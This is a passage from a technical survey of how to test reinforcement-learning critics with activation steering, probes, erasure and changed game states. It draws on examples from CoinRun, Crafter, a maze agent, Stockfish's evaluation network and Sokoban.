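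If w = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, then a state with activity (1, −2) has a score of 1.2 − 3.2 = −2. A fixed addition with α = 1 adds (0.6, 0.8), giving (1.6, −1.2) and a score of 0. An adaptive edit with a target of 2 has to raise the original score by 4. Since w·w is also 4, it adds w, giving (2.2, −0.4) and a score of 2. The table shows two more states.

| Activity | Original score | After fixed addition, α = 1 | After adaptive edit, target 2 |
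|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The fixed addition pushes the third state even further out, although its score was already high. The adaptive edit leaves it alone.

The adaptive formula can only raise a score. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a two-sided version to steer robots. They choose an interval for the probe's reading, move the activity to the nearest end if the reading is outside, and do nothing if it is inside. *LiSeCo* (2024) had earlier derived a closed-form edit of this kind for language models. If the interval shrinks to a single number, the edit gives every state the same score:

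h′ = h + w (α − w·h) / (w·w)

This is the most convenient form for testing a critic, because the researcher sets the score directly.

### The dose-response test

Suppose the probe is logistic and well calibrated, so its score is the log odds of reaching the coin. If the critic computes V = 2 + 8p, where p is the probability of reaching the coin, the predicted values are as follows.

| Probe score | Chance of the coin | Predicted value |
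|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| −1.1 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 9.2 |
| 3.3 | 0.96 | 9.7 |

The predicted value follows a curve with a slope of 2 per unit of score in the middle but only 0.72 at a score of 2.2, and it never exceeds 10. If the measured value rises in a straight line to 12 or 15, the edit is probably changing a stored value, or the output itself, rather than the critic's estimate of the coin's chance.

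The test has four steps.

1. Take stored states from levels that played no part in fitting the probe, some leading to the coin and some to the key.
2. Set each state's score to a series of targets above and below its own. Run the remaining layers once for each target and record the value.
3. Plot value against score for each state, with the predicted curve on the same axes.
4. Repeat with many random directions, moving the activity the same distance each time.

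Looking at the states separately before averaging them helps. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) steered four language models towards 50 concepts and found that the same direction could promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another. In a critic, the slope at the start of each state's curve is the dot product of the value's gradient and the direction, so researchers can calculate every starting slope with little compute and check whether the signs agree.

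Random directions of equal length are a fairly easy control to beat. Shafran and Geva found that a model's output responds mainly to a small set of directions, about 1% of those available, and a random direction overlaps little with them. The output was 38% more sensitive to movement along probe directions than along random ones, and 90% more sensitive along differences between class means. A fitted direction may therefore beat a random one simply because it overlaps more with the directions that affect the output. Directions fitted in the same way to an unrelated label, such as the agent's column on the map, are a stricter control.

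They also trained probes restricted to the sensitive directions, which improved steering by 17% to 118% but reduced detection accuracy by 3%. Such probes are useful for controlling a model but risky for testing a critic. A critic has one output, so for small edits each state has only one sensitive direction, the gradient of the value. A probe confined to that direction would move the value regardless of what the probe had learned about the coin.

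Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, control for general disruption differently, by comparing directions at strengths that change a language model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For a critic, the neutral cases could be states where neither object is left to collect. If the edit changes the value as much in those states as in others, the chance of collecting the coin does not explain the change.

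### How far to push

The sweep should stay within the range of scores found in unedited states, such as −3 to 3 if 98% of them fall there. With a probe vector of length 2, crossing that whole range moves the activity by 3. Adding a fixed 5 along the probe direction would raise every score by 10, so even a state at −3 would end up at 7. The later layers never received such activity in training, so their response to it is poor evidence about how the critic values ordinary states. In the Sokoban work, high targets could make the agent act randomly, and low ones could fail to change its behaviour.

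However, a normal score does not guarantee normal activity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* illustrates this with states that fill a disc. If the radius is 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc, although each coordinate is within its usual range. The paper also found that edits along a mean difference took a language model's activity outside its natural distribution. Some of these departures are harmless, for example when the next layer's weights cancel them, but others activate dormant pathways, as in the patching example. One check for a critic is to measure how far each edited state lies from its nearest unedited neighbours and compare this with the same distance for held-out real states.

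Steering can also change the length of the activity vector. In the first example above, the fixed addition shortens it from 2.24 to 2.0. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that seven language models encoded the concepts they studied almost entirely in the activity's direction. Under strong steering, however, letting the length grow modestly gave up to 1.8 times lower perplexity on ordinary text than holding it constant. Restoring the length in a critic would also rescale everything else in the layer, including information the edit was meant to leave unchanged. It is simpler to record the change in length and test separately how changing only the length affects the value.

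### The classifier's direction and the difference in means

So far, u has followed the weights of a classifier. The main alternative is the difference in means between coin and key states, which mean projection also uses. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes the two using terms from neuroimaging. A probe is a filter, the direction along which a concept is easiest to read, while the difference in means is a pattern, the direction in which the activity moves when the concept changes. A good filter gives little weight to noisy units, even if they carry the signal that later layers use.

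This can produce a false "no". Suppose a critic holds two copies of the outcome z, which is +1 for the coin and −1 for the key. Unit a is z plus noise with variance 1, and unit b is z plus noise with variance 0.01. The critic uses only the noisy copy:

V = 6 + 3.2a

Coin states have an average value of 9.2 and key states 2.8, a gap of 6.4. The best linear classifier weights each unit by its difference in means divided by its noise variance, so its weights on a and b are in the ratio 1 to 100. It relies almost completely on b, the copy that the critic doesn't use. Moving a key state along this direction until its score matches the average coin state changes a by 0.02 and b by 2.02, which raises the value by only 0.06. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the critic doesn't use the outcome, which accounts for the whole gap in value. Moving along the difference in means, (2, 2), raises the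 value by exactly 6.4.

The difference in means can produce the opposite error. The distance critic from the erasure example (V = 6 + 2d) ignores the outcome, and its difference in means is (2, 1.6). Adding that difference to a key state raises the value by 3.2, which makes the critic appear to use the outcome.

| Direction | Critic with two copies (uses outcome) | Distance critic (ignores outcome) |
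|---|---|---|
| Classifier | +0.06, false "no" | 0, correct |
| Difference in means | +6.4, correct | +3.2, false "yes" |
| Difference in means at equal distance | +6.4, correct | 0, correct |

The last row compares only coin and key states at the same distance, as the matched erasure did. A disagreement between the first two directions in a real critic is a reason to look for an unused copy or an unmatched correlate before drawing a conclusion.

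Several experiments on language models show the first error. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions between the two extremes,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ c

where c is again the difference in means and Σ is now the covariance of the activity within each class. A small λ gives the classifier and a very large one gives c. In the example with two copies, the value rises by 0.06 at λ = 0, 2.6 at λ = 0.5 and 5.8 at λ = 5. They tested the series on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference in means. Steering nevertheless worked best closer to the difference in means in all six cases. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect that the difference in means had. For sentiment, it did about as well.

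The unpenalised probe that failed to steer Emneby and colleagues' small transformer is an extreme case, with 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction that had almost no variance. In Llama-2-7B, they searched for any effective direction among the 100 components that the unpenalised probe weighted most heavily, and found none. The penalised probe chosen for its effect lay 26 degrees from the direction that distributed alignment search learned, and the unpenalised probe was almost at right angles to that direction.

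An earlier paper, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), had also found that differences in means classified true and false statements about as well as logistic regression and had more effect on the model's output. But in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared directions across 48 combinations of model and dataset, the difference in means had the weakest effect. Neither the difference in means nor the logistic regression direction is reliably better, and they tend to fail in different ways, so it makes sense to run the dose-response test on a critic with both.

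An edit can also have no effect because the probe is weak. In three language models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions linked to giving in to pressure. Removing the directions with quality scores of 0.632 and 0.710 did not change behaviour, even though the weaker one was statistically significant. Removing the one that scored 0.778 reduced capitulation by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but a null result from a barely significant probe is weak evidence that a critic ignores the outcome.

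### The maze agent's cheese vector

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early example of steering in a game-playing agent. The agent, trained with PPO, received a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. In training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

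The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the agent at its starting square, and subtracted the activity without cheese from the activity with cheese. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that first described the work, gives a two-number example: activity of (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without gives a "cheese vector" of (1, 1). The real vector had 32,768 numbers and came from about halfway through the network. The researchers then subtracted this vector from the network's activity at every step as the agent moved through the maze.

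Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the agent's probability of turning towards the cheese at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Random numbers of similar size made the policy incoherent. The vector also worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which suggests that the vector encoded the cheese's location and not the layout of the walls. In many mazes the steered agent behaved just as if the cheese were hidden, though in a few it did not.

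Adding the vector had no effect. The researchers suggested that the network could already detect the cheese, so a stronger signal changed nothing. The pattern was reversed for a second vector, for the top-right corner. Adding it attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Testing only addition or only subtraction would have missed one of the two effects.

These results all concern action probabilities, so they don't show whether a critic would value the maze differently. If the agent's critic shares the edited layer, the same subtraction could test this. The value should fall to what the critic gives the same maze with the cheese hidden. At the starting square, subtracting the vector exactly reproduces the network's activity on the maze without cheese, so the two values must match there and only the other squares are informative.

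The result could easily differ from the behavioural one. Because the cheese was always near the corner in training, the critic may have learned to base its value estimates on closeness to the corner and not on the cheese. Subtracting the vector would then change where the agent goes but leave the value estimate unchanged.

### Preserving the rest of the activity

Adding a multiple of one direction leaves the activity at right angles to it unchanged. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activity as a large set of features, only a few of them active at once, and then reconstructs the activity from them. Editing these features needs more care because the reconstruction is never perfect. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot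 movements. In three of the four layers they tested in one model, OpenVLA, replacing the activity with its reconstruction reduced task success from 68% to almost zero, even though the reconstructions captured 91% to 99.9% of the variance.

They therefore added only the change in the reconstruction:

h′ = h + (reconstruction with the feature edited) − (reconstruction without the edit)

Suppose the activity is (5, 3), its reconstruction is (4.8, 2.5), and switching off one feature changes the reconstruction to (1.8, 2.5). Adding the difference between the two reconstructions, (−3, 0), to the original activity gives (2, 3). Using the new reconstruction directly would give (1.8, 2.5), which changes the second number even though the feature doesn't affect it. A critic's value responds immediately to such errors, so this correction matters at least as much for a critic.

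Jin and colleagues edited a feature by multiplying its activation, which can't switch on an inactive feature. Doubling a "coin ahead" feature would do nothing in a key state where its activation is zero. The response can also be far from linear. In one task where a robot lifted a bowl, switching a feature off reduced the bowl's maximum height by 14.1 cm, but halving the feature reduced it by only 0.5 cm. Multiplying the feature by 1.5 increased the maximum height by 0.9 cm, and doubling it increased the height by only 0.6 cm.

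Their comparison with other directions supports using several controls. In the part of a second model that generates movements, suppressing the chosen feature reduced success from 99% to 77%. An edit of the same size along a random direction reduced it to 89%, and one along a difference in means reduced it to 90.5%. In OpenVLA, none of the edits had a clear effect.

### One forward pass or a whole episode

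The timing of an edit also matters. In the second model, Jin and colleagues suppressed features for different lengths of time on 12 tasks, starting from positions where the unedited robot succeeded. The edited robot succeeded 83.9% of the time when the edit covered about the last 10 steps, 71.1% when it covered about 30 steps, and 16.7% when it covered the whole episode. They note that persistent edits may accumulate and drive the robot into situations it rarely meets.

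A critic's value can be read after a single forward pass, before the agent moves, so the state is the same with and without the edit. Over a whole episode, the edit can also change the value by changing which states the agent reaches. Suppose an edit to a layer shared with the policy makes the agent turn from the coin to the key, but the critic doesn't use the edited information. In the original state, the value is 9.2 with or without the edit. Five steps later, the agent is next to the key and the value is 2.4. The value has fallen by 6.8 only because the agent is in a worse position.

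Researchers can separate the two effects by saving the later state and running the critic on it again without the edit. If the unedited critic also gives 2.4, the edit has no direct effect on the value there. If it gives 5 while the edited critic gives 2.4, the edit accounts for 2.6 of the fall and the new state accounts for the other 4.2.

In a recurrent critic, an edit at one step can affect the value at later steps. Researchers can replay a recorded episode with the same observations and actions, and apply the edit either once or at every step. Any change in the value then comes from the edit and its traces in memory. Buurmeijer and colleagues point out that some features of an episode can't be decoded early, and that later edits can't undo a choice already made. The replay should therefore start early enough that both outcomes are still possible, but late enough that the probe can tell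 them apart.

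## Checking edits against changed inputs and retrained critics

Researchers edit a critic's hidden activity to imitate a change in the expected outcome, such as a key in place of a coin. They can check the edit against a real change by replacing the coin with a key in the game and running the critic on the new observation. If the edit and the replacement both lower the value from 9.2 to 2.8, the edit has reproduced the effect of a real change. If the replacement barely affects the value but the edit lowers it by 6.4, the edit has an effect that the outcome itself does not have in ordinary play.

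### What a changed game can settle

Changing the game can distinguish between critics that erasure cannot tell apart. The distance critic from the erasure example computes V = 6 + 2d, and the outcome critic computes V = 6 + 1.6z. Both assign a value of 7.6 to a coin state with d = 0.8.

| Change | Distance critic | Outcome critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Erase the outcome with LEACE | 6 | 6 |
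| Replace the coin with a key at the same distance | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Move the coin further away (d = −0.8) | 4.4 | 7.6 |

A changed observation alters every layer of the critic, so it doesn't show where the relevant information is or what form it takes. Replacing a coin with a key also removes yellow pixels, and the critic might respond only to those. A better test of whether the critic predicts outcomes leaves the coin in view and puts a wall across the path to it. If the value falls, the critic is responding to more than the coin's appearance, although it could still have learned to assign lower values when a wall is near a coin. Internal edits can then test which decoded information causes the drop.

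Unlike a swap, an erasure often has no obvious counterpart in the game. In the coin-and-key example, erasing the outcome should move the value to 6, but deleting the coin from the level should move it to 2, because only the key is left. A researcher who expected the erasure to move the value to 2 as well would reject an erasure that had worked.

The change in the game also has to be precise. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, sort changes to a game image by what else they alter. A distortion, such as added noise, changes pixels but not the game. A semantics-preserving change alters the game but keeps the concept of interest, as a mirror image usually does. A "fat-hand" change accidentally alters other relevant things. For example, moving a coin to test the effect of distance may also put an enemy between the coin and the agent. Semantics-preserving changes make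 good controls for a critic because the value should stay the same.

Atrey and colleagues used such changes to check saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on these maps, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. In the Atari game Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the agent's own character. They altered the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it or resetting it to zero at intervals. The highlighting hardly changed, but the agent collected less reward, and how much less depended on the alteration. The correlation between the change in highlighting and the change in reward was at most 0.274. A method for inspecting a network can therefore give stable, plausible results that don't predict what happens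 when the game changes.

### Comparing an edit's effect with the real effect

The most systematic comparison of this kind is *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which studied models that predict the star rating of a restaurant review. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 reviews, changing only one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) at a time, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. The real effect of changing an aspect is the model's output on the rewritten review minus its output on the original. *CEBaB* compared this with the effect each explanation method predicted, and scored direction and size both separately and together.

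Rewriting restaurant reviews to change the food from bad to good raised a BERT model's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. The same change to service raised the model's rating by 1.42 stars and human ratings by 0.98. A critic can likewise give an outcome too much weight, and changing the input measures the weight the critic actually gives it.

Most of the explanation methods did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. Erasure with INLP matched the baseline on the direction of the effect but not on its size. The equivalent baseline for a critic is the difference in value between a coin state and a similar real state that leads to the key. If an internal swap predicts the effect of changing the game less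 accurately than this baseline, it adds little to what the ordinary values show.

One reason for such errors is that erasers are imprecise. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) divided the activity of GPT-2 and Llama 2 into the part that LEACE removes and the part it leaves. Across grammatical concepts and the four review aspects, the remaining part still carried on average 36% of the information about the concept. The removed part also carried about 23% of the other information that the model used to predict the next word. The proportions could be very different in a critic, but these results show why a researcher shouldn't assume that an edit aimed at a concept has the same effect as changing the concept itself.

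### The coin and the wall in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward from a coin at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a PPO agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This result concerns the policy, and a later version of the paper tested the critic separately.

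The researchers averaged the critic's value over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. The coin made no significant difference at any stage.

Testing on ordinary levels could not have shown this, because the coin and the end wall always appear together there. Suppose the value should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. A critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, or 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three give the same values on ordinary levels. Only images that show one without the other can distinguish them, and the results from the 950 images fit the third.

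The evidence rules out a large effect of the coin more convincingly than a small one, because averages over many images can hide an effect of a point or two, or effects that go in opposite directions in different places. Koch and colleagues also mapped how sensitive the value was to each pixel. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but the coin was sometimes prominent, and the researchers concede that it may matter somewhat. Subtracting the value of each image from that of a copy without the coin would be a more sensitive test, because differences between levels would cancel.

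Given the results on the changed images, swapping information about the coin alone should have almost no effect on this critic's value, while swapping information about the wall should have a large one. A probe trained on ordinary levels to predict "the agent will reach the coin" could still succeed by detecting the wall, and steering along its direction might then raise the value as predicted.

Koch and colleagues also made the end wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it reached it. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and fell once it had passed through. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. PPO's policy doesn't use the critic's output to choose actions, so the two can diverge in unfamiliar situations even when they share convolutional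 layers, as they did here. Researchers therefore can't infer from an agent's behaviour which features its critic uses.

It is less clear whether the network represents the coin at all when the coin is out of place. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a second policy to decide when a CoinRun agent should ask an expert for help. A version that received the game image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A version that received only the activity in the next-to-last layer of the original agent's policy asked 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges.

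Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's activity doesn't capture the coin's existence. The evidence is indirect because the second policy may not have used available but hard-to-use information about the coin. Asking near ledges also worked very well, so there was little to gain from using anything else. Probing the same layer for the coin would be a more direct test. Even if that probe failed, earlier layers or the critic's own layers might still contain the information.

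### Weak detection or weak use

The first version of the CoinRun project had a less certain result. It applied attribution, which divides a network's output among its inputs or hidden features, to a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained. The method credited the coin with raising the value estimate on ordinary levels, but generally not on levels where the coin had been moved.

A commenter pointed out that the agent was trained on an older version of CoinRun, which shows the agent's speed in two small squares at the top left of the image. The levels with moved coins lacked those squares, so they differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position. The researchers had also used the altered levels to choose which hidden features to examine and to measure how much each one mattered. A coin feature could have contributed to the value but been too weak to be selected. The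 commenter suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on the altered ones.

The commenter also distinguished two reasons why a coin feature might contribute less when the coin moves. The early layers may detect the coin less well, or the later layers may give the feature less weight. An internal edit can distinguish these, which input changes alone can't do. Suppose the coin feature has an activation of 1 on ordinary levels and 0.2 when the coin is in the middle. The researcher raises it to 1 and runs the remaining layers. If the value rises as much as it does for a coin at the end of the level, the later layers still use the feature and the early layers are failing to detect the coin. If the value stays the same, the later layers don't use the feature in that setting. The commenter expected a mixture of the two.

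### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

The researchers who trained that earlier agent had already compared an internal edit with a change to the game. Their network had five convolutional layers and computed both the value and the action probabilities from its last layer. They looked for directions in the third convolutional layer that contributed to the value, and found some that responded to objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They then changed the next layer's weights so that one of these directions no longer affected its output. This edit projects out the direction, as INLP does for each probe.

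Setting the activity to zero is probably less drastic here than in the erasure example. The directions were close to single channels, and the layer's activations are never negative, so such a channel is roughly zero when there is no buzzsaw.

The researchers ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

| Agent and game | Failures from buzzsaws | Failures from enemies moving left | Failures from enemies moving right |
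|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made failures from buzzsaws 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies was also well targeted, although it increased failures from right-moving enemies too, which may be because enemies can turn round.

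The last row shows that the first edit was incomplete, although the other rows make it look nearly complete. Hiding the buzzsaws in the game raised the failure rate by 31.83 percentage points, while the internal edit raised it by 12.39, or 39% as much. The network must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Repeating the edit produced at most about half the effect of hiding them before it began to damage other abilities. The 39% doesn't measure how much information the edit removed, since detecting a buzzsaw slightly less reliably may be enough to cause a fatal jump. The result does show that an incomplete erasure can have a large and specific effect.

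These results measure failures rather than value estimates, and the edited layer also feeds the policy. The same edit could be used to test the critic on stored images with a buzzsaw ahead. Suppose hiding the buzzsaw raises the value from 0.85 to 0.95, and removing the direction raises it to 0.89. Removing the direction would then reproduce 40% of the effect of hiding the buzzsaw. The value should rise even though the edited agent does worse, because a critic that can't detect the danger will overestimate the value.

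The researchers also found value changes caused by the network misidentifying objects. They searched for moments when the outcome of an action differed sharply from the critic's forecast. The value in this version of the game is the discounted chance of finishing the level. At one moment it jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The researchers used attribution to trace the jump to a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, that the network had apparently detected as a coin. At another moment the value fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw.

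Nothing in the game had changed in either case, so the jumps can't reflect a change in the agent's prospects. They suggest that this critic responds to the appearance of a coin, unlike the critic that Koch and colleagues tested. The two results may be compatible, because the agents came from different training runs and different versions of the game, a rise of 3 points could disappear in an average over many levels, and the false coin was beside a wall, where real coins usually are. But the false coin is a single, hand-picked example, and the explanation for it comes from attribution. Painting over the shape would test that explanation, and adding the same shape in other places would show whether the critic responds to a coin only when it is near a wall.

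### Ordering edited states in Crafter

Crafter allows more exact changes. Naderi and colleagues trained an agent that receives a list of symbols instead of an image, so they could change one inventory item or map square without changing any other input. They tested the frozen critic with what they call an expected ordering.

1. Choose states with some property, such as a diamond directly in front of the agent.
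2. Make altered copies of each state.
3. Use the rules of the game to rank the copies from least to most valuable.
4. Run the critic on each copy, and count a success only if its values follow the ranking.

For the diamond test, they took the state just before the first diamond collection in each successful episode, 3,504 in all. They excluded 21 states in which the agent carried enough material to make a new iron pickaxe, because it could still have collected the diamond after losing the old one. In each remaining state, they either kept or removed the pickaxe and either kept the diamond or replaced it with stone, giving four combinations.

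| Expected result | Number tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond with an iron pickaxe has the highest value of the four combinations | 3,483 states | 95.61% |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe has the highest value of the four combinations | 6,567 states | 87.67% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 states | 99.31% |
| Late-game inventory lowers the value of both an early and a late state | 10,000 episode pairs | 89.06% |
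| Nearby water adds most value when health and water are both low | 9,473 states | 82.25% |
| A nearby cow adds most value when health and food are both low | 9,692 states | 83.24% |

The diamond result is good evidence that the critic's estimate depends on the combination of diamond and pickaxe. A critic that had only learned to associate diamonds with reward would value the diamond just as much without the pickaxe. The plant test is easier to pass, because random values would put two states in the right order half the time.

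The inventory test took one state from 20% and one from 80% of the way through each episode and swapped only their 12 inventory entries. Because the critic uses the inventory as a sign of progress, its values can hide other things it has learned. Naderi and colleagues report that the critic usually gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe, although the pickaxe is needed to collect the stone. An ordering test would count this as a failure even if the critic had learned this requirement, because the extra item also signals that fewer rewards remain.

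The four diamond states can separate the two effects. Suppose the critic gives these values.

| | Iron pickaxe | No iron pickaxe |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Stone in its place | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Removing the pickaxe lowers the value by 0.7 when the diamond is there and raises it by 0.1 when it isn't. If the inventory effect is the same in both cases, losing access to the diamond lowers the value by 0.8. An internal edit that changes only the expectation of collecting the diamond should therefore lower the value by 0.8, not 0.7. These values are invented, but the same subtraction would give a usable prediction for the real critic.

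An ordering alone gives no such prediction, since a critic passes whether it values the best state higher by 0.8 or by 0.001. The diamond gives a reward of 1 and the agent is one action away from it, so the size of the gap would be informative. Naderi and colleagues do report an average gap of 0.652 for the plants, which also give a reward of 1. A gap below 1 is reasonable there, because an unripe plant may ripen later.

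The choice of states also limits the conclusion, because every diamond state came from an episode in which the agent was about to collect a diamond. The test shows that the critic detects a diamond within reach, but not that it can predict whether the agent will reach a distant one. The replacement stone is not completely neutral, because the agent can mine it. All the results come from one training run.

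The ordering test can't identify the critic's internal features, because a critic that had learned a value for each combination of tool and object, without representing the outcome, would also pass. Naderi and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of an implicit world model, but their tests compare only inputs and outputs, so they can't show whether the critic predicts events as part of computing its estimate.

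The altered states would still be useful for an internal test, because they are matched pairs for patching. A researcher could patch along the direction of a probe for "the agent will collect the diamond", from the state with a pickaxe into the state without one, and measure the rise in value. If the critic represents the outcome and uses it, the rise should be close to 0.8. The probe should also be trained on other states, or it may only learn to detect the pickaxe.

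### Retraining a chess network without a concept

A researcher can also remove a concept from the training data and train a new network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, did this with the network that the chess engine Stockfish uses to evaluate the positions it reaches as it searches through possible moves. This network does much the same job as a critic, although it learns from a fixed collection of positions and not alongside a policy.

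The researchers chose six chess concepts, such as positions in which only one player has a pair of bishops. For each concept, they removed every position that showed it from the training data, which was less than 14% of the data, and trained a network on the rest. Stockfish with that network then played 9,000 games against Stockfish with a network trained on all the data. The loss in playing strength is given in Elo points, the standard chess rating scale, on which a player rated 21.7 points below an opponent is expected to score about 47%.

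| Positions left out of training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns are on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Probes of the fully trained network detected the bishop pair and the knight pair with almost the same accuracy, but leaving out the bishop pair did about twice as much harm as leaving out the knight pair. This agrees with amnesic probing in language models, where probe accuracy was also a poor guide to how important a property was to the model.

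Pálsson and Björnsson compared a linear probe, a decision-tree probe and a small neural network probe. They calculated how well each probe predicted the loss in Elo, first from its accuracy on the full network and then from how much its accuracy fell on the network trained without the concept.

| Probe | Correlation of accuracy with Elo loss | Correlation of the fall in accuracy with Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
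| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 |

With only six concepts, correlations of about 0.7 could easily arise by chance, so the prediction errors are more informative. Predicting each concept's loss as the average of the other five gives a mean error of about 10.2 points. Using the neural probe's accuracy reduces the error only to 8.8, but using the fall in its accuracy reduces it to 3.7. Subtracting the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network, a common precaution, gave no better predictions than raw accuracy.

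The neural probe also did better in a test where the information was known to be present. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction became almost perfect, so the 32 numbers must have contained nearly everything about the position, including whether White had a queen. As training went on, the linear probe became less accurate on the compressed layer, while the neural probe became more accurate as the reconstruction improved. A linear probe could similarly miss outcome information in a critic that compresses its input heavily. But a nonlinear probe doesn't supply a single direction to edit, so it is more useful for checking whether information remains after an edit than for designing one.

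### Why retraining and editing can disagree

Editing a trained critic changes the information available at one layer, whereas retraining produces a different critic, which may learn to reach the same values in another way. Suppose the coin is always on the left of the level and the key always on the right, and a critic that distinguishes them by colour outputs 9.2 for coin states and 2.8 for key states. Erasing the colour information from this critic moves both values to 6. If the researcher instead trains a new critic with both objects painted grey, it can learn to use their positions and still output 9.2 and 2.8. From the retrained critic alone, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the original didn't depend on colour.

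The opposite disagreement is also possible, because the positions removed from the chess data contained information about more than bishops, and a network that never saw them might play worse for other reasons. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge this risk, so they checked how each network valued the pieces. The network trained without bishop-pair positions valued the second bishop less than the other networks did, and the one trained without queen advantages valued the queen at about half a pawn less. But the network trained without knight-pair positions valued the second knight more. These changes in evaluation are more relevant to testing a critic than the Elo losses, which also depend on the search and on how often each kind of position arises.

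The networks retrained without positions containing a concept still received every bishop on the board as input. For the less important concepts, probes were about as accurate on these networks as on the full network. Retraining removed the chance to learn how a concept affects value, but the information was still there to decode. Erasure instead removes the information from a network that has already learned how the concept affects value.

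The study of restaurant reviews included a similar contrast. CausaLM trains a new model that cannot represent a chosen aspect and compares its output with the original's, while INLP edits the original model. INLP predicted the direction of the real effects better. Abraham and colleagues suggest that a close connection to the original model may explain the better results.

Retraining is still useful for testing whether accurate values require an outcome or whether other information can replace it. In an actor-critic agent, the researcher should keep the policy fixed and train only new critics, all on the same recorded episodes. Otherwise the new agent may play differently, which would change its true values as well as its estimates. Even critics trained on identical data will disagree somewhat if they start from different random weights. Training several new critics on the full data would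 show how large this disagreement is, and only a larger difference could be due to the missing outcome.

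## A worked case: the Sokoban agent's plan and its critic

Most of the parts of a critic test already exist for an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have decoded its future moves from its hidden activity, edited that activity to change its route, and identified where the network stores the plan. They have also suggested how the critic might turn the plan into a value, but the experiments so far measure the agent's actions, not the critic's output.

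### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make a level unsolvable.

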